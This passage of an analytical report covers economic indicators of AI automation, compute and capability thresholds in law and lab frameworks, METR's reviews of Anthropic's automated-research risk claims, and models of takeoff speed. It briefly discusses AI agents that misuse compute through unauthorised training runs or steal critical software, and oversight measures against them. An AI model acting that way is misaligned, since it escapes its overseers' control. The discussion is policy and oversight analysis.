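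Narrower statistics should change sooner. Employers usually stop hiring before they dismiss people, so vacancies in a single occupation may fall well before national employment does. Data from freelance platforms could change even earlier, because a client can switch from a person to an AI between one project and the next. According to Scale Labs, the early successes on the Remote Labor Index were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and finding data. If Upwork published monthly prices and project counts by category, researchers could see whether demand for people was falling faster in these categories than in those where AI still fails.

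### Why the statistics lag behind the tests

Much of the delay comes from adoption. An insurer may have to deal with old software, address its lawyers' concerns, and wait for a contract with another supplier to expire. Its competitors may wait to see how it goes.

Firms then have to reorganise. Factories that replaced a central steam engine with one large electric motor gained relatively little at first. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines to suit the flow of work, which took decades. An insurer that uses AI to write the same letters faster is like a factory that has only replaced its engine. It might gain much more by using the customer's phone to assess a dent and paying for the repair the same afternoon, but it would need a different kind of claims department. While the insurer makes that change, its staff spend time on the new system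 as well as on claims, so its measured productivity may fall.

Statisticians will also miss part of the gain. If customers get clearer letters at the same price, measured output may not change. Free advice from a chatbot adds nothing to GDP, and if it replaces a paid consultation, GDP falls.

The need for human correction also delays automation. Hong and colleagues point out that a person still has to find and fix every mistake in an output that meets 65% of the requirements. Better models can therefore help workers for years without replacing anyone, until the models are reliable enough that firms hand over the whole task.

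Capability tests can detect progress during this period, especially if they measure more than passes and failures. On the Remote Labor Index, graders also compare pairs of AI outputs to see which is better, and these comparisons showed steady improvement when hardly any model was passing. Comparison results improve first, then the pass rate rises, then firms hand over tasks, and only later do employment and output respond. The chart-making task at Epoch AI went through the first three stages within a single test programme.

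Nobody knows how much warning these benchmarks give. GDPval scores were already high in early 2026, but economic statistics showed very little effect. GDPval's tasks are so self-contained that Brand and Burnham expect even a perfect score to mostly mean that workers delegate and check more, as programmers now do. The pass rate on the Remote Labor Index deserves more attention because a pass means a client could have bought the result.

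### The work that tests leave out

The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It excludes physical labour and anything that requires dealing with the client, such as tutoring or customer service. GDPval selects largely digital occupations. Since remote computer work accounts for about a third of GDP, a model could get perfect scores on both tests while two thirds of the economy remained untested. Weighting tasks by wages doesn't correct this, because tasks missing from a test get no weight.

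This gap is a serious problem for anyone using these tests to predict explosive growth, because much of the work of building machines is physical. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, with the notable exception of autonomous vehicles, which have reached mass-scale deployment. Driving shows that physical work can be automated before much office work is, although roads are far more standardised than homes.

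A useful test of physical work would send robots to places they had never seen. They might have to replace a socket in 50 different houses, with an electrician judging the results and the evaluator recording how often a person had to step in. This would be slower and more expensive than anything in GDPval, so a suite could include only a few such tasks, preferably ones that limit how quickly more machines can be produced.

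The number of robots also limits how much physical work AI can take over. The hundreds of millions of AI workers in Li and Bye's estimate couldn't do physical work without robots, and a million robots working around the clock would supply only as many hours as about four million people. Robot production figures would therefore show the most physical work AI could take over, and would show it somewhat in advance because factories take time to build.

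## Compute thresholds and capability thresholds under each view

Lawmakers have mostly based thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model. AI companies have voluntarily based theirs on what a model can do, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for a model's ability to do AI research.

### Training compute as a first filter

A developer can work out how much computation a training run will need before it starts, but can't know how capable the model will be. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters a language model uses for each token by the number of tokens in its training data, then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs about

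$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 4.8 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, each a single addition or multiplication.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using total training compute as a first filter. Developers would notify regulators of models above the threshold and test them, and the results would determine which safeguards the models need. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious error than requiring testing and paperwork for a harmless one above it, because the dangerous model may get no scrutiny.

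Three laws use such a line:

| Law | Operations | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days; developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework |
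| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

The model in the example would fall under the European rules but not the American ones. Exceeding the European threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest, and the Commission can also apply the rules to a model that used less compute. In California, a company that has trained one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer, but it has to report on a release only if the released model is itself above the threshold.

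### Why a fixed line loosens

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, backslashN (2026) notes that the total includes reinforcement learning after the main training run. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, points out that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

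McCandlish also says that because the rules relied on this threshold alone, they had already failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. IT之家 reports that Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026.

Suppose a legislature sets the line at 10²⁶ and algorithmic efficiency then grows sixfold a year, near the middle of the published estimates.

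| Years after the law | Compute needed to match a model that was on the line at the start | What a model just under the line is worth in the original year's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |

If efficiency grows sixfold a year, then after three years a developer could train a model equivalent to one trained with 216 times the original compute limit without having to report it. Lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about 15 months of progress at this rate, 25 months if efficiency only tripled each year, and 12 months if it grew tenfold. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, so the reduction Anthropic wants would do little more than restore the law's original strictness.

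Training budgets also grow, so more models cross a fixed compute threshold every year, even as it lets more capable models stay below it. The threshold can therefore cover a mediocre model from an inefficient developer but miss a better one from an efficient developer. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, and expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of them.

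Regulators could lower the compute threshold every year to match algorithmic progress, but they would need to know the rate. After three years, the threshold would be 27 times lower if they assumed threefold annual progress and 1,000 times lower if they assumed tenfold. The tenfold assumption would put it at 10²³ operations, or roughly 70,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford. A law based on that assumption could soon cover hundreds of developers with no realistic prospect of building a dangerous model.

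The same problem affects proposed international agreements. backslashN describes one, Plan A, that would let developers share algorithmic advances because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, an unmonitored cluster might be enough to train one. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If so, and if newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations.

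OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its main training run. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better algorithms lower the loss, so the limit wouldn't loosen as algorithms improved. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A company could stay within the limit and still make its models much better at research.

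### Triggers that would follow automated research

Training compute is a poor guide to the software feedback loop, which can speed up progress without larger training runs. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic in 2026 and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's acceleration. People who worry about this loop would want triggers based on how companies do research.

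Experimental compute is one candidate for a threshold. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A company with the same ratio that trained a model on 9 × 10²⁵ operations would have used another 8.1 × 10²⁶ on experiments. Its total would be nine times the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the model would stay below it. A threshold for total research compute would apply to this company, but it would also apply to one that used the same amount for safety experiments.

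A trigger based on the inference compute used to run AI researchers would track the feedback loop more closely, because it would follow the size of the automated workforce. But a fixed limit would also loosen over time. If models became 2.5 times as efficient to run each year, the same limit would allow 2.5 times as many automated researchers of the same quality each year. A limit on the share of all compute used for research would avoid this drift, but a company could stay under it by selling more inference to customers while its automated workforce kept growing.

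Either trigger requires companies to sort their computing jobs by purpose. An agent that fixes a bug in the training code is doing AI research, but the same agent might repair the billing system an hour later. Anthropic has begun to publish some of this information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates compute, how much research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what value of its published measurements would lead it to limit anything.

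Some proposals go further and restrict research compute directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. Bodkin and colleagues cite a related proposal to cap compute for capabilities research and make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. These limits would slow the feedback loop, but companies would lose research they consider valuable, and inspectors would have to detect experiments disguised as customer work.

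#### Models that never leave the company

A developer can use a model for research for months before releasing it, or never release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic revealed it had a more powerful model than Claude Mythos and no plan to release it. The model scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three internal models that appeared on Kaplan's charts in December. The latest, from November, was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

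Rules that apply only at public release would not cover any of these models while they were doing research. California partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But that requirement also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so an efficient internal model could still fall below the threshold.

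A better trigger would apply when a company first gives a model broad access to its research systems. That would bring outsiders in early enough to matter. But companies constantly test new versions, and reviewing every one would be slow and expensive. Regulators could limit the burden by requiring a review only when a model beats the last reviewed version by a set margin on research tests.

### Triggers that would follow automation across the economy

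The automation of ordinary work depends more on how much AI is in use than on the size of any training run. A ten-year-old model would still replace insurance claims handlers if it could settle claims cheaply enough. People who watch the broad economy would therefore tie obligations to total inference capacity or scale of deployment.

A government might promise to review its retraining budget once the world's AI chips could supply as many working hours as a tenth of its workforce. It could estimate this capacity from chip orders, without seeing any company's private data. But capacity is only an upper limit on automation. By the previous section's estimates, many countries could soon reach this threshold whether or not AI could do the jobs.

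Such a trigger would also have to cover far more than the leading AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and all the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. The rest could run openly available models in ordinary firms. This is less of a problem for monitoring AI research, because only a few well-known companies do frontier research.

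Crude deployment triggers already exist. The EU AI Act lets the Commission consider a model's reach when deciding whether it poses systemic risk, and presumes a high impact on the European market once 10,000 registered business users have access. The $500 million revenue conditions in California and New York are meant to spare small firms, but they also concentrate duties on companies that sell a lot of AI. Neither the number of users nor revenue measures how much work AI has taken over. For example, 10,000 law firms could each use a model for an hour a month, while a single insurer used it to replace 5,000 people.

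| Trigger | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute | Large research programmes with small final training runs | Teams that learn more from each experiment | Sorting every job by purpose; burdens on safety research |
| Inference compute for research | A growing automated workforce | Gains from more efficient or more capable AI researchers | Disclosure of commercially sensitive research plans |
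| First internal use | Powerful models before release | Heavier research use of models that have already passed review | Delays to routine testing |
| Total inference capacity | An economy with enough chips for mass automation | Whether AI can do the work, and who uses it | Many false alarms |
| Scale of deployment | Products with wide economic reach | Intensive use by a few firms, including AI companies | Duties on popular but harmless products |

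The readings behind the two sets of triggers can move in opposite directions. If a company shifts chips from research to serving paying customers, research-based readings fall and deployment readings rise. That change would be welcome to someone worried about the software feedback loop but not to someone worried about job losses. It would leave total compute the same, so a single limit on total compute couldn't be used to detect it.

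### Three companies' thresholds for AI research

Capability thresholds avoid the problem of algorithmic progress because they apply to what a model can do, however little compute it took, but deciding what to test is difficult. OpenAI's wording below comes from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

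| Company | Threshold | Evidence used | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-level research teams in fields such as AI, energy, robotics and weapons; doubling the pace of AI progress counts as dramatic | Staff surveys, research tasks and the slope of a capability index | A more comprehensive risk report and planned safeguards |
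| OpenAI, "High" | The effect equals giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Research and engineering tests | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Research tests and the observed pace of progress | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
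| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Research engineering tests, with an earlier alert level | Stronger security and a review of the safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same tests | Still stronger security and a review of the safety case, including for large internal deployments |

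The companies would reach their thresholds at very different times. Anthropic would reach its threshold if AI doubled the pace of progress. OpenAI's measure of pace requires a fivefold increase, though a superhuman research agent could meet the company's threshold sooner. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the meaning of "substantially". The companies also compare progress with different periods, which greatly affects the result. For example, if the pace of progress doubled every two years, a company that always compared it with the previous year's pace would never measure a gain of more than about 40%.

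The companies' own assessments also differ. FutureSearch (2026) reports that Google DeepMind lists both of its levels as not reached for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set in October 2025. FutureSearch put the chance that this met the strict terms of the goal at only 43%, mainly because of doubts about the system's autonomy. An intern is also a lower standard than a mid-career engineer, so outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether OpenAI's "High" threshold has been reached.

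Anthropic's threshold has changed most. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, its earlier policy had one level for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. The current version compares AI with whole research teams. It also separates what Anthropic thinks the industry should do from what Anthropic will do alone. Anthropic explains the change by citing a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on several developers and its earlier policy committed it to act regardless of what the others did.

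Critics say Anthropic has weakened its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Under version 3.0 of the policy, according to *The pause Anthropic deleted*, a pause requires the company's leaders to judge both that Anthropic is ahead in the AI race and that the danger is material. Anthropic's argument that a pause by one company could leave less careful rivals in front is reasonable as far as it goes. But if reaching a threshold leads mostly to a longer report, measuring it correctly matters much less.

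#### Earlier and more specific triggers

Other researchers have proposed thresholds below full automation. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which grew out of an expert workshop, sets one where AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development, and another where AI could rapidly improve itself to catastrophic capabilities. Its four recommendations ask developers to

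- understand the safety-critical details of how their models are trained and tested, even when AI does the work
- detect AI agents that misuse compute, for example by starting unauthorised training runs
- quickly tell their governments about catastrophic risks that emerge from automated research
- secure critical software against theft by people or AI agents.

Developers would have to put these measures in place before reaching the relevant threshold. This order is sensible because building a monitoring system may take longer than the next jump in capability. By the autumn of 2026, AI was writing most new code at the leading companies, so the first threshold was at least close.

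Bodkin and colleagues instead propose testing whether researchers understand their own work. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research and ask the team responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could, and repeated failures would block releases. The test gives a clear result without anyone having to estimate how much AI has sped up research. However, a team could understand every experiment while the pace of progress doubled, so audits would protect human oversight better than they would warn of acceleration.

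Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which one warned that making a red line more specific also weakens its connection to the danger of an intelligence explosion. A threshold such as "80% on a replication test" is easy to check but may have little to do with the pace of research, which is relevant but much harder to measure.

### Looking for a change of slope

Anthropic's main attempt to measure the pace uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds internal benchmarks to public ones, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. The company chooses a breakpoint date, fits one line to its models' scores before that date and another to the scores after it, and divides the second slope by the first. A ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it.

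Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, showed how sensitive the result is to the breakpoint.

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The ratio of 4.3 comes largely from one large jump over two months. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the ratio would have been roughly half as large. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend, or about five months of progress at that pace, but Claude Opus 4.7, released shortly afterwards, was only one point above it. The jump could be the start of a faster trend or a single gain from an unusually large model.

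Even a clear change of slope wouldn't show that AI had caused it. Anthropic attributed the Mythos jump to advances by its human researchers. It estimated that AI would need to make staff about 40 times as productive to double the pace of progress, and its staff reported only a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts doubt on even the fourfold figure. But Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a true fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast.

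If the pace of progress is proportional to labour productivity raised to the power of labour's weight in research, Anthropic's estimate implies a weight of about 0.19 and Greenblatt's about 0.4. At one third, the weight used earlier for compute bottlenecks, an eightfold gain in productivity would be enough to reach the threshold. The same survey result could therefore be far from the threshold or close to it, depending on this weight, which nobody has measured well.

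By November, with more models to compare, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If both the 1.9 and 80% figures are right, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. A threshold that counts only AI's contribution would then remain uncrossed even though the overall pace had nearly doubled.

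The choice of benchmarks also matters. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says Anthropic's index probably includes more coding and work by AI agents than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. He gives more weight to Anthropic's index because those skills matter more for the feedback loop. That is a good reason to use it for research automation, but Anthropic is grading itself on partly private tests, so someone else needs to check the results.

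### METR's review of Anthropic's reasoning

METR has examined Anthropic's case on automated research twice in 2026. In February, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. The model had saturated most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the conclusion but finds the evidence inadequate.

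The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50%. The survey would therefore have looked equally reassuring whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 40% or zero. METR recommends adding an option for less than 1% or letting people enter their own number.

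Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Three thought replacement was likely with improvements, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five to clarify their views but did not do the same with anyone who had given a reassuring answer. Four then agreed that the model fell short. The fifth never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, which METR thinks could have influenced them.

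METR's more basic objection is that full automation is the wrong thing to rule out. If AI did all the coding, ran every experiment and analysed every result while people only chose the research direction, progress could be much faster. Anthropic could still correctly say that AI had not replaced its researchers.

Anthropic also treated AI research as an early proxy for dangerous research in other fields, because it assumed AI would automate its own field first. METR thinks that assumption is probably right but wants an argument for it, such as comparisons of AI with experts in each field. METR accepted the low risk estimate largely because of outside evidence, including its own tests and several months of public use with no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. That kind of evidence won't exist for a model used only inside the company.

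The second review covered the models Anthropic had by July 15. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic concluded in its August report that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, though it was less confident than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR saw, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2 and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

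In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, goes further, saying that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appears to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

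The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. When a threshold is this hard to measure, the company decides what a borderline result means. It could give up that discretion by publishing its central estimate and range, and by promising to act once the chance of having crossed the threshold exceeds, say, 20%. That rule would suit an early warning better than waiting until a crossing is more likely than not.

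### Should there be a threshold for ordinary work?

None of the three frameworks has a comparable threshold for the automation of work in general. They focus on capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. Anthropic's threshold comes closest because it includes research in energy and robotics, but *Autonomy Threat Models* explains that the company chose those fields because rapid progress in them could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. An AI that replaced all claims handlers but did not speed up such research would not reach any of these thresholds.

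There is a case for adding a capability threshold for economy-wide automation. Developers see early what their models can do and which tasks customers give them, while employment statistics may not show the change until firms have stopped hiring. A developer could agree to notify the government when a model passed, say, half of a set of realistic projects weighted by wages, and to provide figures on its use by occupation. This would give the government some time to prepare before the effects reached the labour market, which it would need because retraining programmes take years to set up.

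The case against giving such a threshold the same consequences as one for AI research is stronger. Loss of control over AI could be sudden and irreversible, so it can make sense to secure a model or delay its use before anyone has been hurt. Job losses usually build up across thousands of firms, and governments can respond as they happen with income support, training and taxes. Protecting a model against theft doesn't help people who lose their jobs. If one developer held back a useful office model, employers could buy a similar one elsewhere, and customers would lose the benefits in the meantime.

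A company also has no special authority to decide how much unemployment is acceptable in exchange for cheaper insurance, which is a political choice. Governments already tie some spending to labour-market statistics. In the United States, for example, extended unemployment benefits can begin automatically when a state's insured unemployment rate reaches 5% and is at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years.

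A threshold for ordinary work could speed up such programmes without restricting AI. If an AI system scored highly on realistic projects, developers would have to share usage data and officials would have to start monitoring vacancies in the affected occupations. The government would then release money for training if vacancies fell, and income support if unemployment rose. If the high score turned out to be a false alarm, the government would have spent little more than the cost of collecting the data.

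## What each set of indicators says about takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from moderate to transformative capability or impact. Forecasters measure it in at least two ways, and the same events can look fast by one measure and slow by another.

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. The tasks come from the whole economy, but research drives part of the process, since the model includes hardware research and partial automation as well as growing spending on compute.

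Davidson measures takeoff speed by how long AI takes to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do 100%. Suppose this takes four years. The share might rise by 20 percentage points every year, which would give governments plenty of warning. Or it might stay near 30% for three and a half years while AI took over AI research, then rise to 100% in six months. Davidson's measure gives four years in both cases. It would also miss some of the acceleration if AI could do all AI research while it could still do only 15% of cognitive tasks in general.

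The other measure is how many years of AI progress, at the recent rate, happen in one calendar year. It requires no data on ordinary work, but it does require choosing which rate of progress counts as normal. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while models not trained to reason at length have gained 6 points a year. A 28-point gain in one year would equal two years of progress at the first rate and nearly five at the second.

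### Forecasts by mechanism

Davidson and Tom Houlden use the second measure in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from the moment a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research labour. From then on, they hold compute fixed and assume that nobody pauses to check what the AI is doing.

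Three parameters drive the result:

- **The initial speed-up.** Software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- **The returns to research.** These determine whether progress then speeds up or slows down. The range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and progress accelerates above 1.
- **The distance to the limits of software.** Efficiency can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before no better algorithms remain. As software approaches this limit, the returns fall to zero.

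After each doubling of software efficiency, the model calculates how long the next one will take:

$$T_{\text{next}} = T \times 2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

Here $T$ is the current doubling time, $r$ is the return to research after allowing for fixed experimental compute, and $p$ measures how well many researchers can work in parallel. Software efficiency doubles every three months at the start, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. If $p$ were 0.5, an $r$ of 1.2 would make each doubling take about 6% less time than the last, and an $r$ of 0.8 would make each one take about 9% more.

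Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They put the chances of the same amounts of progress within four months at about 40% and 10%.

The 60% figure depends less on runaway feedback than it might seem. It is based on the assumption that software has produced half of recent progress, so fitting three years of total progress into one year takes six years' worth of software progress. An eightfold speed-up that lasted for a year would exceed that without any further acceleration. Fitting in ten years of total progress would require software progress to average 20 times its old pace, so most scenarios that reach it need both further acceleration and distant limits on software progress.

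The initial speed-up therefore matters a great deal, but there is little evidence about its size. Five AI researchers in one survey guessed that the 900-fold increase in labour would speed up overall progress by 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. When they estimated each source of the gain separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the mean rose to 14. Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

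The network model of growth includes chips and the rest of the economy. Davidson and colleagues run a simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the simulated economy reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. The six years cover the whole run-up to the singularity, and most of the growth would come near the end, so this forecast can't be compared directly with the forecast of three years of progress in one.

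In the simplest equation that produces a singularity, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time remaining, so most of the acceleration comes near the end. With six years to go, the growth rate takes three years to double, another year and a half to double again and nine months to double a third time. If growth started at 3% a year, it would reach 6% after the first three years, and people could easily attribute that rise to an investment boom.

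Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who argue that ordinary work matters more, expect several visible waves of job automation before AI greatly speeds up science. Davidson and Houlden report that Erdil and Barnett also doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold. Effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so such an explosion would deliver roughly one ordinary year's worth of progress. Davidson and Houlden expect it to continue for several orders of magnitude.

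80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* takes a position between these. It suggests that even if the algorithmic research loop fizzles out, other feedback loops could still transform society, but over five to 20 years instead of a few months. Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed is therefore about which loop will dominate.

### The time between generations

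Ord's condition for a singularity is that generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to finish in a finite time. Halving the time with each generation, as in the earlier example, would be fast enough, but times can also approach zero too slowly. Suppose generation $n$ of AI takes $12/n$ months, so that the first takes 12 months, the second 6 and the hundredth less than four days. The total time for all generations would still be infinite.

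Real loops differ greatly in length. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, improving pretraining takes months, and improving the software around an existing model can take seconds. The loops that take seconds improve only a small part of the system and probably soon run out of improvements. The slower loops likely have a minimum length that automation can't reduce.

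Ord therefore expects any explosion to go through phases. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI shortens the loop, the growth rate climbs until the loop can't get any shorter, and growth then settles at a much faster exponential rate. Eventually progress levels off. On this account, the model no longer describes reality by the time it reaches the singularity at the end of the six-year simulation, but the acceleration before that point could still happen.

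The interval between generations is therefore itself an indicator, and Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report it, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Doubling times are not a substitute, because a loop that takes one week and doubles capability has the same doubling time as one that takes two weeks and quadruples it, but only the length of the loop determines whether a singularity is possible. Release dates are also a poor substitute, because a company can release three products from one pretrained model or use a generation internally without releasing it.

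An interval that fell from a year to six months and then to three would be strong evidence that research was moving at machine speed. A steady six-month interval would rule out a singularity while it lasted, but progress could still be dangerously fast. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce ten years of human-paced progress every year.

Epoch AI has raised the related concern that a singularity could come later than simple models imply, because there is a limit to how much research can be done in parallel. A million AI researchers can test a million ideas at once, but they can't test an idea that depends on the result of an experiment still running.

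### What recent readings show

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted the curves to earlier models only, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added another model and repeated the test. This is a much better test than seeing which curve passes closest to all the points, because a flexible curve can fit almost any past data.

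Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, all except WeirdML. On those three, two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, one for models trained to reason at length and one for the other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. But the three measures that accelerated all concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so they don't independently confirm that AI has improved faster at everything.

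The most important result for takeoff speed is that Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely, because several other curves that bend upwards predicted individual measures almost as well. A single step up to a faster steady pace can produce nearly the same data for a year or two as the beginning of explosive growth.

Progress is also hard to judge because its apparent speed depends on the scale. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. Similarly, if a model goes from failing once in every 100 hours of work to once in every 1,000, the time between failures rises tenfold, while hourly reliability rises from 99% to 99.9%. A time horizon could therefore rise towards infinity merely because a model had stopped failing on the kinds of task in the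 test.

Later ECI scores suggest some further acceleration. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and a rise of 14 points a year would have brought scores to about 168 by November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, about five months ahead of that trend. The average gain between the two models is 19 points a year, but one strong release can change that average a lot.

#### OpenAI's pretraining record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured as log-perplexity on code that the company had kept out of training. Lower values are better. The measure has no pass mark and, unlike exam scores, does not saturate.

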